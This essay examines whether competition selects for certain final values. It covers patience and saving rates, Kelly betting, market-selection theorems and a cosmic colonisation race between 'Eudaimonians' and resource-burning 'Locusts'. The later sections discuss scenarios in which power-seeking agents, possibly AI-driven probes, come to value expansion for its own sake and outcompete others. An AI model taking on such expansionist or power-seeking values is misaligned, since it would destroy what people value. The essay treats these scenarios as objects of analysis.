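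Taxes can have a similar effect. In the example with discount rates of 1 and 3 percent, a yearly tax of 2 percent on the patient agent's wealth alone would stop its share from growing. Taxing everyone's wealth at the same rate would slow both agents' growth equally and leave the gap between their growth rates unchanged. To counteract selection for patience, a tax has to fall more heavily on those who save, or on the large fortunes that saving produces.

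Governments always have a reason to tax capital. The legal scholar Hemel (2024) notes in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* that once people have made all their saving decisions, the optimal tax on capital is generally agreed to be 100 percent, because a tax today can't discourage saving that has already happened. A government that expects people to keep saving has to resist this temptation, and a 500-year savings plan works only if every government during those 500 years resists it.

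In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that advanced AI could weaken several of these obstacles. Wars and spendthrift heirs have broken up many large fortunes, but AI might make the world more stable and let people control what their descendants do with an inheritance. At present, extra machines lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them, so when the rich accumulate more capital, returns fall and wages rise. If machines could do all the work, this check on inequality would disappear. Almost everything would then belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs, and particularly to those among them who saved the most and invested for the longest term. Trammell and Patel think only a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous than they have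 ever been.

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital can outgrow labour without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus what savers require for waiting, which he considers an extreme assumption. Whether it holds matters a great deal for how rich the patient become and whether workers keep a decent share of income, but less for who owns the capital, because in Becker's model the most patient household takes over when returns do fall to that level.

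### Why haven't long views already won?

Few people and institutions are patient, which is strange if patience pays so well. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this puzzle in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He observes that financial returns have long been well above growth rates, so any nation, religion or firm with a long view could have bought future influence cheaply, yet hardly any did.

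Hanson considers three explanations. One is that genes still set our discount rates. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources for a child in the next generation about half as much as resources now. Rogers used this kind of reasoning in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* to derive a long-term interest rate of about 2 percent a year. Another is that people are terrible at long-term planning, and that those who manage other people's money steal or waste it. His favourite is that cultures learn slowly and haven't yet found reliable ways to make long plans or hold assets for them. Instead they have relied on things like converting outsiders and having many children, whose proceeds are hard for an agent to embezzle.

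None of these obstacles looks permanent. A foundation or a machine has no genetic reason to discount its successors' interests by half. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson predicts that competition will eventually produce organisations that care about the distant future and plan for it effectively, and that these organisations will come to dominate. He would like this to start sooner, because he thinks neglect of the future is the biggest thing wrong with the world. He admits some hesitation about creating powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of the people alive at the time.

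### What do the patient want?

Hanson expects there may still be fights after Long View Day over which direction the future should take. That seems right, since someone with a low discount rate could want orchestras, statues, happiness for strangers or a thousand-year tyranny.

But some values give an agent reasons to spend within a lifetime, such as caring about one's own old age, particular living people, or those in pain today. Impersonal values, such as wanting as much knowledge or happiness as possible at whatever time, give no such reasons. Selection for patience therefore favours impersonal benevolence over ordinary kindness, but it also favours impersonal malice and dynastic pride. The man who wants orchestras in five hundred years is safe until then, but if he then spends everything while the competition continues, his share falls to zero, as the concert-goer's did.

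If a completely patient agent, one with a discount rate of zero, has logarithmic utility, the formula sets its spending at zero forever, so it never gets anything it wants. Trammell notes that no best plan exists in such cases, because spending more slowly is always better but never spending is the worst plan of all. Such an agent needs some reason to stop saving, such as an end to the opportunities for growth.

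Selection on saving also depends on how quickly an owner's wants run out. In Trammell's more general formula, wealth grows at

(r − δ) / γ

where γ measures how fast extra spending loses its appeal. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. Suppose the return is 5 percent. A completely patient agent with γ = 2 grows at 2.5 percent a year, because it sees little point in being enormously rich later and spends more now. An agent with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 1 percent grows at 4 percent, so the less patient agent wins. The order reverses if the return falls below 2 percent. While returns stay high, then, saving selects for wants that are hard to satisfy as well as for patience. Someone who would like ever more orchestras has an advantage over someone who would be content with a few.

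Patience may also be linked to particular values by accident. If the most patient people at the start mostly happen to be founders of dynasties, dynastic values will spread with their money. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson adds that a longer view leaves people less freedom to do as they like. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours can spend them making art and doesn't need to eat. Someone with a ten-year view has to work and keep their friends, and a nation that wants to prosper for a century has to worry about debt and fertility.

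In Hanson's examples, patience restricts what people do in the meantime. A patient art lover can accept such restrictions to get more art later. The restrictions threaten final values only if the waiting never ends, or if the art lover's successors forget what the saving was for.

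## Beliefs and attitudes to risk in long-run wealth

People who save also have to decide where to put their savings. Two equally patient investors may choose differently, one buying a little of everything and the other putting it all into a single gold mine. The choice depends on how much gold they expect to find and how much they would mind losing the money. Beliefs about gold are not final values, but how much people mind losing money often depends on what they want it for. Someone who wants one fine orchestra gets most of what she wants from the first few million, so she has little reason to risk them for more. A man who wants as many statues as possible, and values the thousandth as much as the first, would accept gambles that she would refuse. If competition favors one of these attitudes to risk, it also selects on final values.

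### Which firms survive?

Economists first debated this question about firms. In 1950 Armen Alchian wrote that firms that make profits survive, whether they profit by calculation or by luck. They only have to do better than their actual rivals, just as in a race "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the ...". In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, claiming that businesses that happen to act as profit maximisers would prosper and expand while the rest lost resources, so economists could assume that firms maximise profits even if no manager tries to. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe how others extended the argument to investors, arguing that those who forecast best should accumulate wealth until market prices reflect their forecasts. Blume and Easley call the general idea that markets move resources towards rational decision-makers the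 market selection hypothesis.

The hypothesis can fail when profits are uncertain. "Maximising profits" then most naturally means maximising the expected value of all the dividends a firm will ever pay, with later ones discounted. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that firms which do this almost surely fail in finite time. Such a firm keeps a reserve up to some limit and pays out everything above it, so a run of losses eventually uses up the reserve. Firms that hold more back have a chance of lasting forever. Dutta and Radner concluded that after a long time "practically all of the surviving firms will not have been maximizing ..." (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, 2008). The owners of the failed firms may have no regrets, since they received the dividends they wanted.

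### Betting on a biased coin

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which way of betting makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, and the statistician Leo Breiman analysed the rule further in 1961. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads at even odds as often as he likes. In each round he stakes a fraction f of his wealth. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so his expected wealth grows each round by a factor of

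0.6 (1 + f) + 0.4 (1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

This is largest when he stakes everything. But over many rounds he will win about 60 percent of the time, so his wealth typically grows at a logarithmic rate of

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per round. This is largest at f = 0.2, where it comes to about 0.020, or 2 percent a round. Above a stake of about 39 percent it is negative, so a gambler who bets too much on a favourable coin goes broke slowly. If he starts with 1 unit of wealth, the results after 100 rounds look like this:

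| Stake in each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 13,800 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

A gambler who stakes everything each round still has money after 100 rounds only if he wins every one. The chance of that is about 1 in 15 billion trillion, but he would then own 2^100 units, which is why the average is so large.

An investor with logarithmic utility, who gets the same satisfaction from every doubling of her wealth, would prefer the 20 percent stake. Kelly's rule therefore seems to imply that competition favours one attitude to risk. In asset markets the odds aren't fixed, because prices depend on who is trading, but Blume and Easley proved a similar result for them in 1992. According to the summary in Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), if all agents save according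 to the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcome eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody does this, the winners need not be the agents with the most accurate predictions.

If saving is held fixed, someone whose final values make her more cautious than a Kelly gambler would lose her share of wealth. This seems to count against the strategy-stealing argument, but people who dislike risk may also save differently.

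### What happens when people choose how much to save

Alvaro Sandroni modelled investors who choose both how much to save and how to invest, as did Blume and Easley in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). Both found that attitudes to risk then make no difference to who survives, provided that markets are complete and total wealth is bounded. An investor survives if her share of total wealth doesn't shrink to zero in the long run. Markets are complete if people can trade claims on every possible event at every date, such as a claim to a ton of wheat if next summer is dry.

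The proof begins with the fact that people in complete markets keep trading until no further trade would benefit both sides. Write u′(c) for the satisfaction an agent gets from one more unit of consumption. Write β for the agent's discount factor, which is the weight it puts on a benefit one period later, and P for the probability it assigned in advance to the events that have actually happened by time t. For any two agents,

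u₂′(c₂) / u₁′(c₁) = K × (β₁/β₂)^t × P₁/P₂

where K is a constant that depends on how much each agent had at the start. If agent 1 is more patient, or gave a higher probability to what happened, the right-hand side can grow without limit. The left-hand side must then do the same. One way would be for u₁′ to fall to zero, but agent 1 would have to consume an unlimited amount, and there is only so much to consume. So u₂′ must grow without limit, which means that agent 2's consumption shrinks to nothing. The shape of an agent's utility function affects how fast this happens, but not whether it does.

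If the same kind of random event repeats independently, each agent has a survival index

s = ln β − I, where I = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the probability the agent assigns to it. The sum I, called the relative entropy, is zero for accurate beliefs and positive for all others. It is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which the agent underestimates the probability of the outcome that occurs. Every agent whose index is below the highest in the population vanishes with probability 1.

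The biased coin shows what the index means in terms of money. Suppose two equally patient investors with logarithmic utility trade claims on each toss. The accurate investor puts 60 percent of her investments into claims that pay on heads, while the other, who thinks the chance of heads is 55 percent, puts in 55 percent. Every head multiplies her wealth relative to his by 0.60/0.55, or about 1.09, and every tail multiplies it by 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. The logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.0051 a round, which is the relative entropy of his beliefs. Blume and Easley note that wealth shares in this market change by the same formula Bayesian statisticians use to update the probabilities of rival hypotheses.

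Patience can make up for error. Here an accurate investor competes with a more patient one who believes 55 percent:

| Investor | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | ln β | I | Survival index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 0.990 | 60% | −0.01005 | 0 | −0.01005 |
| Patient | 0.995 | 55% | −0.00501 | 0.00509 | −0.01011 |

The accurate investor wins, but if the other had a discount factor of 0.9951 instead of 0.995, he would win.

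The accurate investor's advantage takes a very long time to show. The gap between the indices moves the logarithm of the investors' wealth ratio by 0.000056 a round, while luck moves it by about 0.1 in either direction. After 10,000 rounds the accurate investor has only a 52 percent chance of being richer. By then one investor will probably be hundreds of times as rich as the other, mostly because of luck. The effect of the gap matches one standard deviation of luck only after about 3 million rounds, and would take almost 400 even if both investors were equally patient.

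Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) likewise finds selection against wrong beliefs "excessively slow" when everyone has the same preferences. QuantEcon's economics lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* simulates two investors who start with equal wealth. One overestimates economic growth by 0.2 percentage points and the other estimates it correctly. The probability that the accurate investor is wealthier is 76 percent after 200 periods and 94 percent after 1,000.

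This theorem is mostly reassuring about final values. Accurate beliefs help an agent get almost anything it wants, and people who love orchestras can hire the same forecasters as people who love statues. Selection for accuracy would change the mix of final values only if people with certain values also tended to hold false beliefs, as in a sect that forbids its members to doubt its founder's prophecies about the price of land. Caution doesn't cause someone who loves a single orchestra to lose her share of wealth. Her patience still affects that share, for the reasons that Ramsey and Becker gave.

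### Where caution costs something

Real markets are far from complete. For example, nobody sells a claim that pays out if a particular country goes to war in the year 2500. Blume and Easley show that the theorem can fail in incomplete markets, and their later survey gives a simple example. Two traders can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles their money every period. The first trader knows this, while the second believes that it triples his money. Both save more when they expect a higher return, so the first saves a quarter of his wealth each period and the second saves three-eighths. Because both earn the same return, the second trader's wealth grows faster, and by the tenth period the accurate trader has 2.5 percent of their combined wealth.

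If there were a market for bets on the asset's return, the first trader could win the second trader's money. Without one, the second trader is disappointed every period but ends up owning nearly everything, because his mistake makes him save as if he were patient. But according to Blume and Easley, Sandroni pointed out that investors with both accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility have an advantage in incomplete markets too.

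Economic growth also brings attitudes to risk back in. Suppose everyone has a utility function of the kind behind Trammell's general saving formula, with γ equal to 1 in the logarithmic case and higher for people whose wants run out sooner. If the total amount to consume grows at rate G, Blume and Easley's revised index ranks agents by

ln β − I − γG

Suppose G is 2 percent a year and the coin is tossed once a year. An accurate investor with γ = 1.5 competes with an equally patient investor who has γ = 1 and believes that heads comes up 55 percent of the time. The second investor's error lowers his index by 0.005, but the first investor's higher γ lowers her index by 0.01 relative to his. The second investor therefore dominates the market in the long run, as he would at any growth rate above about 1 percent. Yan also concluded that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor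 with badly mistaken beliefs dominate the market.

This is the effect that appeared in Trammell's formula, where a high γ leads people to save less when returns are high. Blume and Easley observe that it would happen even in a world without any risk, so they think it misleading to call γ "risk aversion" here. (Their survey contains a related formula for how fast an accurate investor pulls ahead when odds are fixed, and prints 1 − γ as its denominator. The saving and betting rules given just before it imply that the denominator should be γ, and the printed version would divide by zero for logarithmic utility.)

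When growth stops, the original theorem applies again, but by then a group with a high γ may have lost most of its share.

Investors who consume nothing until the end can't compensate for caution by saving more. An accurate investor with γ above 1 takes less risk than he would under Kelly's rule. An optimist with the same γ takes more risk, so his portfolio may be closer to the one that grows fastest. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) finds that the optimist outlasts the accurate investor if he overestimates the economy's growth rate by less than 2(γ − 1)σ², where σ is the volatility of growth. In one of the paper's examples, γ is 5, σ is 18 percent and true growth is 12 percent, so an investor who expected any growth rate between 12 and 38 percent would outlast the accurate one. With logarithmic utility, the accurate investor always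 outlasts the inaccurate one.

The same paper shows that an investor's influence on prices doesn't have to shrink with his wealth. In its opening example, a company will pay a single dividend of between 0 and 1, and everyone has logarithmic utility except one eccentric investor. He buys claims that give him nearly all of the dividend if it is tiny and very little of it otherwise. His purchases roughly halve the share price, however small his fortune is, because even a little wealth matters a great deal when everyone else would be nearly destitute. Wealth measured in ordinary times can therefore understate how much a group may own later, for example if the group has prepared only for a catastrophe and one occurs.

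### Caution about risk and caution about time

The usual utility functions use a single parameter, γ, for both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. This is why attitudes to risk drop out of the original theorem. A more cautious investor chooses a different portfolio, but γ also changes how much she saves, and the two effects offset each other, so only the accuracy of her beliefs matters for her long-run wealth.

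The economist Jaroslav Borovička separated the two in a 2020 paper by using recursive preferences, in which γ now measures only dislike of risk and ρ measures dislike of uneven consumption. In the setting QuantEcon describes, one investor has accurate beliefs and another, with the same preferences, is too optimistic. The optimist gains from holding more risky assets, which pay better on average, and loses from the larger swings in his wealth. If ρ is below 1, he also saves more, because he expects high returns.

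Both investors can survive only if risk aversion, γ, is greater than ρ. For example, if ρ is 0.67 and an optimist overestimates growth by half a percentage point, the accurate investor takes over when γ is between about 0.39 and 1.47. Both survive when γ is between 1.47 and 10.7, and the optimist takes over when it is higher. Accurate beliefs can therefore be a handicap among people who strongly dislike risk, because they lead an investor to take too little risk to keep up with the optimist.

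Some people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. Scott Condie studied investors who consider a range of possible probabilities and judge each plan by the probabilities least favorable to it. According to Blume and Easley, he found that these investors can survive alongside accurate ones if the economy as a whole carries no risk. If it does carry risk, someone has to bear it and earn the reward. Investors who refuse to bear it are driven out, at least if the truth lies well inside the range they consider. An agent whose final values made her plan for the worst case would be at a disadvantage in such an economy, though she might still prefer the safety.

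### Values that are linear in resources

Blume and Easley's theorem assumes that extra consumption brings diminishing satisfaction, and that nobody would risk being left with none. Some final values don't fit these assumptions. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible may value the billionth as much as the first. An agent's values are linear in resources if every unit of resources produces the same amount of what it wants. Such an agent cares only about the expected amount, so it would stake everything it had on Kelly's bet in every round.

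QuantEcon reports that in Borovička's model, as investors' dislike of risk shrinks towards zero, either investor may end up with all the wealth, depending on who gets ahead early. So among agents who hardly mind risk, luck can determine whose values prevail in the long run.

Suppose a group owns 1 percent of the world's resources and someone offers it a gamble with a 1 in 100 chance of owning everything, and otherwise nothing. Its expected share stays at 1 percent, so a group with linear values would be indifferent. If the chance were slightly better, it would accept, even though its values would then disappear in almost 99 cases out of 100.

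Kelly's game is different because total wealth isn't fixed. A group that stakes everything each round raises its expected wealth by 20 percent a round, but its expected share of the world's wealth falls toward zero. After ten rounds it has only a 0.6 percent chance of owning anything, and since its share can't exceed 100 percent, its expected share is at most 0.6 percent. Such a group is betting on the rare outcomes in which total wealth is far larger.

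A limit on total resources would give even this group a reason to bet cautiously. Suppose nobody can ever have more than about a million times the group's starting wealth. If the group staked everything each round, it would have about a 0.004 percent chance of reaching the limit, which would take 20 rounds. If it staked 20 percent of its wealth each round, it would be practically certain to reach the limit eventually, typically after about 700 rounds. The slower method gives the group far more on average, provided it is patient and the resources will still be there. So linear values lead to reckless betting mainly when time is short, for instance because rivals will soon have claimed everything.

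### Is ruin by choice a kind of selection?

The group that accepts the 1 percent gamble loses nothing by its own standards. The strategy-stealing argument implies only that the group will keep its expected share, and it does. Like the concert-goer who spends her money early, the group could have copied its rivals but preferred not to. But anyone predicting the future should be 99 percent confident that it won't contain this group's values.

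Ordinary insurance can similarly make expected shares of wealth differ from typical ones. Cautious owners pay others to bear their risks, and owners with linear values would willingly sell them this insurance. If the risks are large and hard to spread, the insurers' expected share rises because they charge more than the average loss, but they also become more likely to go bankrupt. The cautious owners give up some of their expected share and become more likely to survive. Such a market therefore selects for linear values if selection is measured by expected shares, but may select against them if it is measured by what usually happens.

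The second meaning seems closer to people's worry that competition will eliminate what they care about. But a defender of the strategy-stealing argument can fairly reply that nobody in this market has to give up anything they would rather keep. An owner who wants a future that reliably contains some happiness, not just the largest expected amount, has diminishing returns and can buy the insurance.

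### One coin or many

A group's long-run wealth also depends on whether its members face the same risks. Suppose a million people with linear values each repeatedly stake everything on their own coin, with a 60% chance of doubling their money each time. After 20 rounds only about 37 of them still have money, but they own about 38 times as much as the whole group had at the start. Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann made a similar argument in 1991 about "noise traders", who trade on worthless information. They argued that each one will probably do badly, but that a lucky few can get rich fast enough to increase the whole group's share of wealth.

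Blume and Easley reply that this confuses two limits. With infinitely many traders there is always someone who has been lucky so far, but any finite group eventually runs out of lucky members. In the example with a million people, the chance that anybody has money left after 40 rounds is about 0.1 percent. A group a million times larger would last only about 27 rounds longer.

The group would do much better if its members pooled their money after every round and divided it up again. About 60 percent of a million separate coins would land heads in each round, so the group's wealth would grow by close to 20 percent, with swings of about a tenth of a percentage point and no danger of ruin. A cautious investor with access to a million separate coins would also stake nearly everything, so the two attitudes to risk would lead to almost the same bets.

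Pooling doesn't help when everyone's bets depend on the same event. If a group spreads its farms over many islands and harvests fail independently, the islands that do well can restock the others. But islands that all depend on the outcome of one war win or lose together. A disaster that destroys the same fraction of everyone's wealth makes everyone poorer but doesn't change their shares of the total.

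## Values that want expansion for its own sake

A perfectly patient saver may never get what he is saving for, because waiting a little longer would always get him more. A Locust wants growth itself, so it gets what it wants as it grows and never has to hold anything back for a later purpose. If this lets Locusts grow even slightly faster than agents who want happiness or orchestras, the first premise of the strategy-stealing argument fails and competition selects for Locusts.

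### Shulman's race

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-term future, considered a contest between two advanced civilisations that live near each other in an otherwise empty universe and begin colonising it at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for huge numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to enlarge their territory as fast as possible, and the lives they create are worth much less, or are worse than nothing. If the Locusts captured almost everything, the universe would contain little of value. But an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe that belonged entirely to the Eudaimonians.

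Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would keep up almost exactly, because they could expand at nearly top speed and start producing happiness only after they reached the most distant galaxies within range.

Both sides would use self-replicating probes, machines that travel to a star, build copies of themselves from what they find there, and launch the copies onwards. Each probe would need an AI, astronomical records and a large library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to make people happy at the end might add one part in a billion to that. Since engines, fuel and factories would weigh far more than the data, Shulman guessed that the instructions would slow a probe by about a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and collisions with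 meteorites or the uneven spacing of stars would matter much more. The instructions could also be very short, telling the probe only to obey later orders that follow behind the frontier. (Shulman expected error-correcting codes to keep them intact.)

Even a trillionth would be too much in an infinite universe. Suppose unclaimed stars went on forever and each one belonged to whoever reached it first. Let d be the distance between the two home stars, and ε the fraction by which the Eudaimonians are slower. If they fly directly away from the Locusts, they start with a lead of d and lose a fraction ε of every light-year they travel. The Locusts therefore catch them after about

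d / ε

light-years, and sooner in other directions. The Eudaimonians end up with a ball of space roughly d/ε across, and the Locusts get everything outside it. For home stars 10 light-years apart, the results are:

| Eudaimonians' speed handicap | Width of their territory |
| --- | --- |
| One part in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years |
| One part in a billion | 10 billion light-years |
| One part in a million | 10 million light-years |
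| One part in a hundred | 1,000 light-years |

In endless space, all of these are a vanishing share of the total. But our universe is expanding, and galaxies recede faster the further away they are, so Shulman put the limit of what anyone can reach at a few billion light-years. With a handicap of a trillionth, both sides hit this limit long before the Locusts overtake anyone, and they split the galaxies about evenly. With a handicap of 1 percent, the Eudaimonians get less than one galaxy. As a rough estimate, which ignores the stretching of space during the journey, a handicap between such close neighbours must be well under one part in a billion to be harmless.

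### Burning the cosmic commons

The instructions are probably that small a handicap. An unwillingness to waste resources could be a more serious one. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes a wave of colonists who settle at one star, launch a new generation of "seeds" towards the next, and cannot enforce property rights in places nobody has reached yet. Only colonists whose strategy sustains the highest average speed will stay near the front. Those who linger to enjoy a star system fall behind, and their descendants find the stars ahead already taken.

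Selection in this model works equally well whether colonists want speed for its own sake or hurry because they love exploring or fear their neighbours. Hanson thought we could therefore predict things such as how long they would stay at each stop and how many seeds they would launch, without knowing their technology or preferences.

The frontier would also be hard to police. In a mailing-list exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson pointed out that unrestricted colonists already move at the fastest possible speed, so any effective property rights would have to slow them down. If a few cheats then got ahead, the effort needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that some of our descendants might want to strip their surroundings as fast as possible and others might want to disturb them as little as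 possible, and that which kind prevails again depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

Selection of this kind also needs many generations. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives evolutionary pressure plenty of time to work. *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg, instead describes a single solar system sending probes directly to every galaxy within reach. Few generations then separate the original designers from the final settlers, so fast strains have much less opportunity to displace slow ones. The designers' choices matter more, although they might still choose to burn a lot of resources.

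In the comments under his own post, Hanson agreed with Shulman that a group controlling a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of the unburned resources. The group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use a star system for its own purposes only once that system was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson added that this "does require a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

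### How much would Locusts gain by burning more?

If Eudaimonians can burn resources too, Locusts gain an advantage only by burning resources that Eudaimonians would refuse to burn. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith gives the example of Locusts that arrive in a galaxy and burn it as fast as they can to reach the next one perhaps 1 percent sooner. This would look crazy to anyone who wanted to use galaxies for something, even for paperclips. But if the Locusts stayed 1 percent faster, they would take almost everything.

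Shulman's post contains part of an answer. While there is a lot of territory left to win, Eudaimonians also have good reason to burn resources, because the territory they gain can later support more happy lives than the burned resources would have. Suppose burning one galaxy wins extra territory equal to 1 percent of the galaxies still ahead. With 10,000 galaxies ahead, the Eudaimonians would burn one to win 100. With 50 ahead, burning one would win only half a galaxy, so they would stop while the Locusts carried on. In this example, the Locusts' extra burning wins less territory than it uses up, and it happens late in the race, when little is left to win. Burning the last galaxies reached wins no further territory, so only someone who values burning itself has a reason to do it.

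The speed of light also limits how much faster a civilisation can travel by burning more. Speeding up a probe from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light makes it 0.9 percent faster and takes about three and a half times as much energy. Reaching 99.99 percent adds less than a tenth of a percent and more than triples the energy again. Two civilisations that both burn heavily will therefore travel at almost the same speed. The remaining difference may still matter between neighbours ten light-years apart, since at these speeds it is far larger than one part in a billion. The Eudaimonians can't assume that everyone reaches the same top speed, so they have to match the Locusts' burning for most of the race.

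This leads to a second kind of loss. If each side burns 1,000 galaxies, neither gains on the other, and 2,000 galaxies are gone. Paperclip makers might agree to go slower, but Carlsmith expects no such deal with Locusts, because they like burning. The Eudaimonians could keep half the territory and still lose most of its potential value.

He may be a little too quick, because whether a Locust would accept a border treaty depends on what it wants. One that cares about how much it eventually consumes might accept a treaty that gave it more galaxies than it expected to win by racing, but one that values going as fast as possible at every moment has no reason to sign.

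Shulman gave a reason to doubt that anyone would create such creatures, which is that the first launches would require a huge mobilisation of resources, and mindless replicators are unlikely to inspire one. But Carlsmith thinks there is a gradient towards such values, since at each step an agent that cares a little more about power for its own sake may have a slight advantage. Pure Locusts might then appear after a long series of half-Locusts, without anyone having set out to build them.

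### Could Locusts take what others hold?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to Carlsmith's pessimism in a comment on the talk. He thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence is dominant in space, at least in most respects. In his view, even letting Locusts compete without restraint would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation.

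Defenders are said to have the advantage in space because things there are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly. Whoever gets to some resources first can use a small fraction of them for defence, and an attacker would have to send far more to overcome it. The main counterargument is that the most efficient large structures may be easy to attack because they can't dodge. Defenders would then have to build less efficient ones, so defence would take a lot of resources in practice. Chain reactions are another danger, for example if Locusts could set off supernovas with few resources or benefited from doing so.

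Millidge (2025) makes the case in much more detail in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, though he warns that he is not a physicist. He imagines a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy attacking an equally advanced one in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Each can use the energy of its whole galaxy. He assumes known physics, so nothing travels faster than light.

The attacker's most frightening weapon is a laser. Stars across Andromeda could power beams totalling about 10^35 watts, focused on a target a few hundred kilometres across. (Millidge says this would vaporise the Earth in ten microseconds, but his own figures imply about a thousandth of a second.) The beam would arrive without warning. But the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. It can therefore hit a star or a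 planet, whose orbit is predictable, but not a habitat that has been changing course at random in the meantime.

Fast projectiles can steer towards moving targets as they approach, but at 90 percent of the speed of light they arrive more than a quarter of a million years after the light from their launch. Defenders can also make a projectile miss without destroying it, by using a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course. Space is so empty that it will almost certainly hit nothing else. Invasion ships are at a greater disadvantage because they must carry fuel to slow down, and braking would make them visible for thousands of years before they could fight.

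To defend itself this way, a cautious civilisation would have to abandon most of its fixed installations around stars and scatter its people and industry among billions of wandering habitats. Millidge thinks it would use energy less efficiently and might think more slowly, because very powerful minds need to be compact for their parts to communicate quickly. This is much the same disadvantage as the soft targets in the discussion of Greenblatt's estimate.

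The defender's advantage also shrinks when the two sides are closer. Millidge expects only a small advantage between neighbouring solar systems, because attackers then aim with information that is years old instead of millions of years old. Shulman's two civilisations start out ten light-years apart, so they would meet where defence is weakest. An unprepared civilisation like ours could lose everything in a surprise attack. *Colder Wars*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, claims that mutual deterrence won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed.

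If both sides survive to control whole galaxies, though, Millidge expects a paperclip maker to leave its neighbours alone, because it would lose more paperclips in a war than it could hope to gain. He makes an exception for attackers that don't mind such losses, and some Locusts might be like this. Carlsmith similarly worries about arms races because Locusts might love building weapons. But even an attacker that enjoys using up resources eventually runs out of them. If destroying one unit of resources takes ten, a Locust galaxy could use up everything it has and destroy only a tenth of an equally large neighbour.

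Defence dominance would give Eudaimonians good protection for what they already hold, but it would not help them reach unclaimed galaxies first. Greenblatt's 20 percent therefore seems too low for anyone who expects Locusts to win many of those galaxies, or expects everyone to use up a lot of resources racing for them. If defence dominance fails, Eudaimonians might not lose everything, since they could also attack Locusts.

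### Haste

Arriving early matters more if people can easily hold on to whatever they reach first. In an 80,000 Hours video about Millidge's essay, Rob Wiblin concludes that a land grab lasting a few million years may decide almost permanently who owns what. Greenblatt himself noted that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect first, and he considered this potentially about as serious as Locusts.

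Shulman's example shows how expensive reflection could be. Suppose both civilisations' probes travel at practically the speed of light, but the Eudaimonians launch T years late because they want to think about it. They reach a distant galaxy first only if it is more than T light-years closer to them than to the Locusts. Their share of distant territory is then

(1 − T/d) / 2

With d at 10 light-years, they get half if they launch on time, a quarter if they launch five years late, and nothing if they launch ten years late, because by then the Locusts have reached their home star. For rivals on the same planet, even a short delay could be decisive, though accidents along the way would make the smallest leads matter less.

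Without rivals, the same delay would mean losing almost no territory. If the furthest reachable galaxies are about 10 billion light-years away, and each year of waiting brings that limit closer by about a light-year, a year's reflection loses roughly three ten-billionths of the territory. The heavy penalty for reflection would therefore come almost entirely from competition.

The Eudaimonians can avoid much of this by launching first and reflecting later. Their probes could claim territory and wait for orders, as Shulman suggested. This works if they are undecided only about how to use the galaxies, but not if they are unsure whether to launch at all or first need safeguards that would have to travel with the probes. Nor would it help people who care about how the expansion is carried out. Carlsmith gives the example of a strategy that causes a lot of suffering, which some agents adopt only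 because they never think about it. They might be horrified if they did, but by then they would own more than the agents who thought about it before expanding.

### Recklessness

Some agents might also accept dangers to the whole world that others would refuse. Suppose a new engine would raise a group's share of all resources from 1 percent to 2 percent, but might destroy everything. If the group's values are linear in resources, it will use the engine whenever the chance of disaster is below 50 percent. The owners of the other 99 percent bear nearly all of the risk, and they can't usefully steal the strategy because they can't double their share.

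Christiano included recklessness in his 2019 list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, but considered it a minor problem. His view has some merit. An agent with plans for the distant future loses them if the world ends, whether it wants paperclips or happiness. If every group used the engine, their shares would return to roughly where they began but the danger would remain, so even the reckless group would do better under an agreement that nobody used it. Recklessness is therefore mostly negative-sum. A technology would shift many resources between values only if it were dangerous enough for some groups to refuse it and useful enough to make the others much richer.

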